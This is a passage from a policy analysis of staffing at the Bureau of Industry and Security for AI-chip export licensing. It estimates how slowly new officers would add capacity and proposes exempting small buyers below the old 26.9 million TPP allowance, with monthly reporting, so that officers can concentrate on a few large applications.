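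Clearer instructions would also save time, because vague questions in an application lead to calls or defective filings. BIS seems to be moving away from clearer instructions, however. Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS analysis, that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

New officers would need time to get security clearances and to learn the regulations, the chips and the ways companies hide their owners. If each recruit does half an officer's work in the first year and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, 14 recruits would add the work of only about four officers that year. Departures since 2024 have also left BIS with fewer experienced people to teach them. Fourteen people recruited in January 2027 would help little with applications due before the February deadline and would reach full speed only in 2028.

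Until then, BIS could have its present officers review fewer sales more closely. If it exempted annual purchases below the old 26.9 million TPP allowance and required monthly reports on them, the 94 smaller buyers in the example could order without waiting. Officers would examine six applications, covering 84% of the computing power, and could spend days on each instead of hours. BIS would lose the chance to stop a small diversion before it happened, and it would have to check the reports every month for large buyers posing as small ones.
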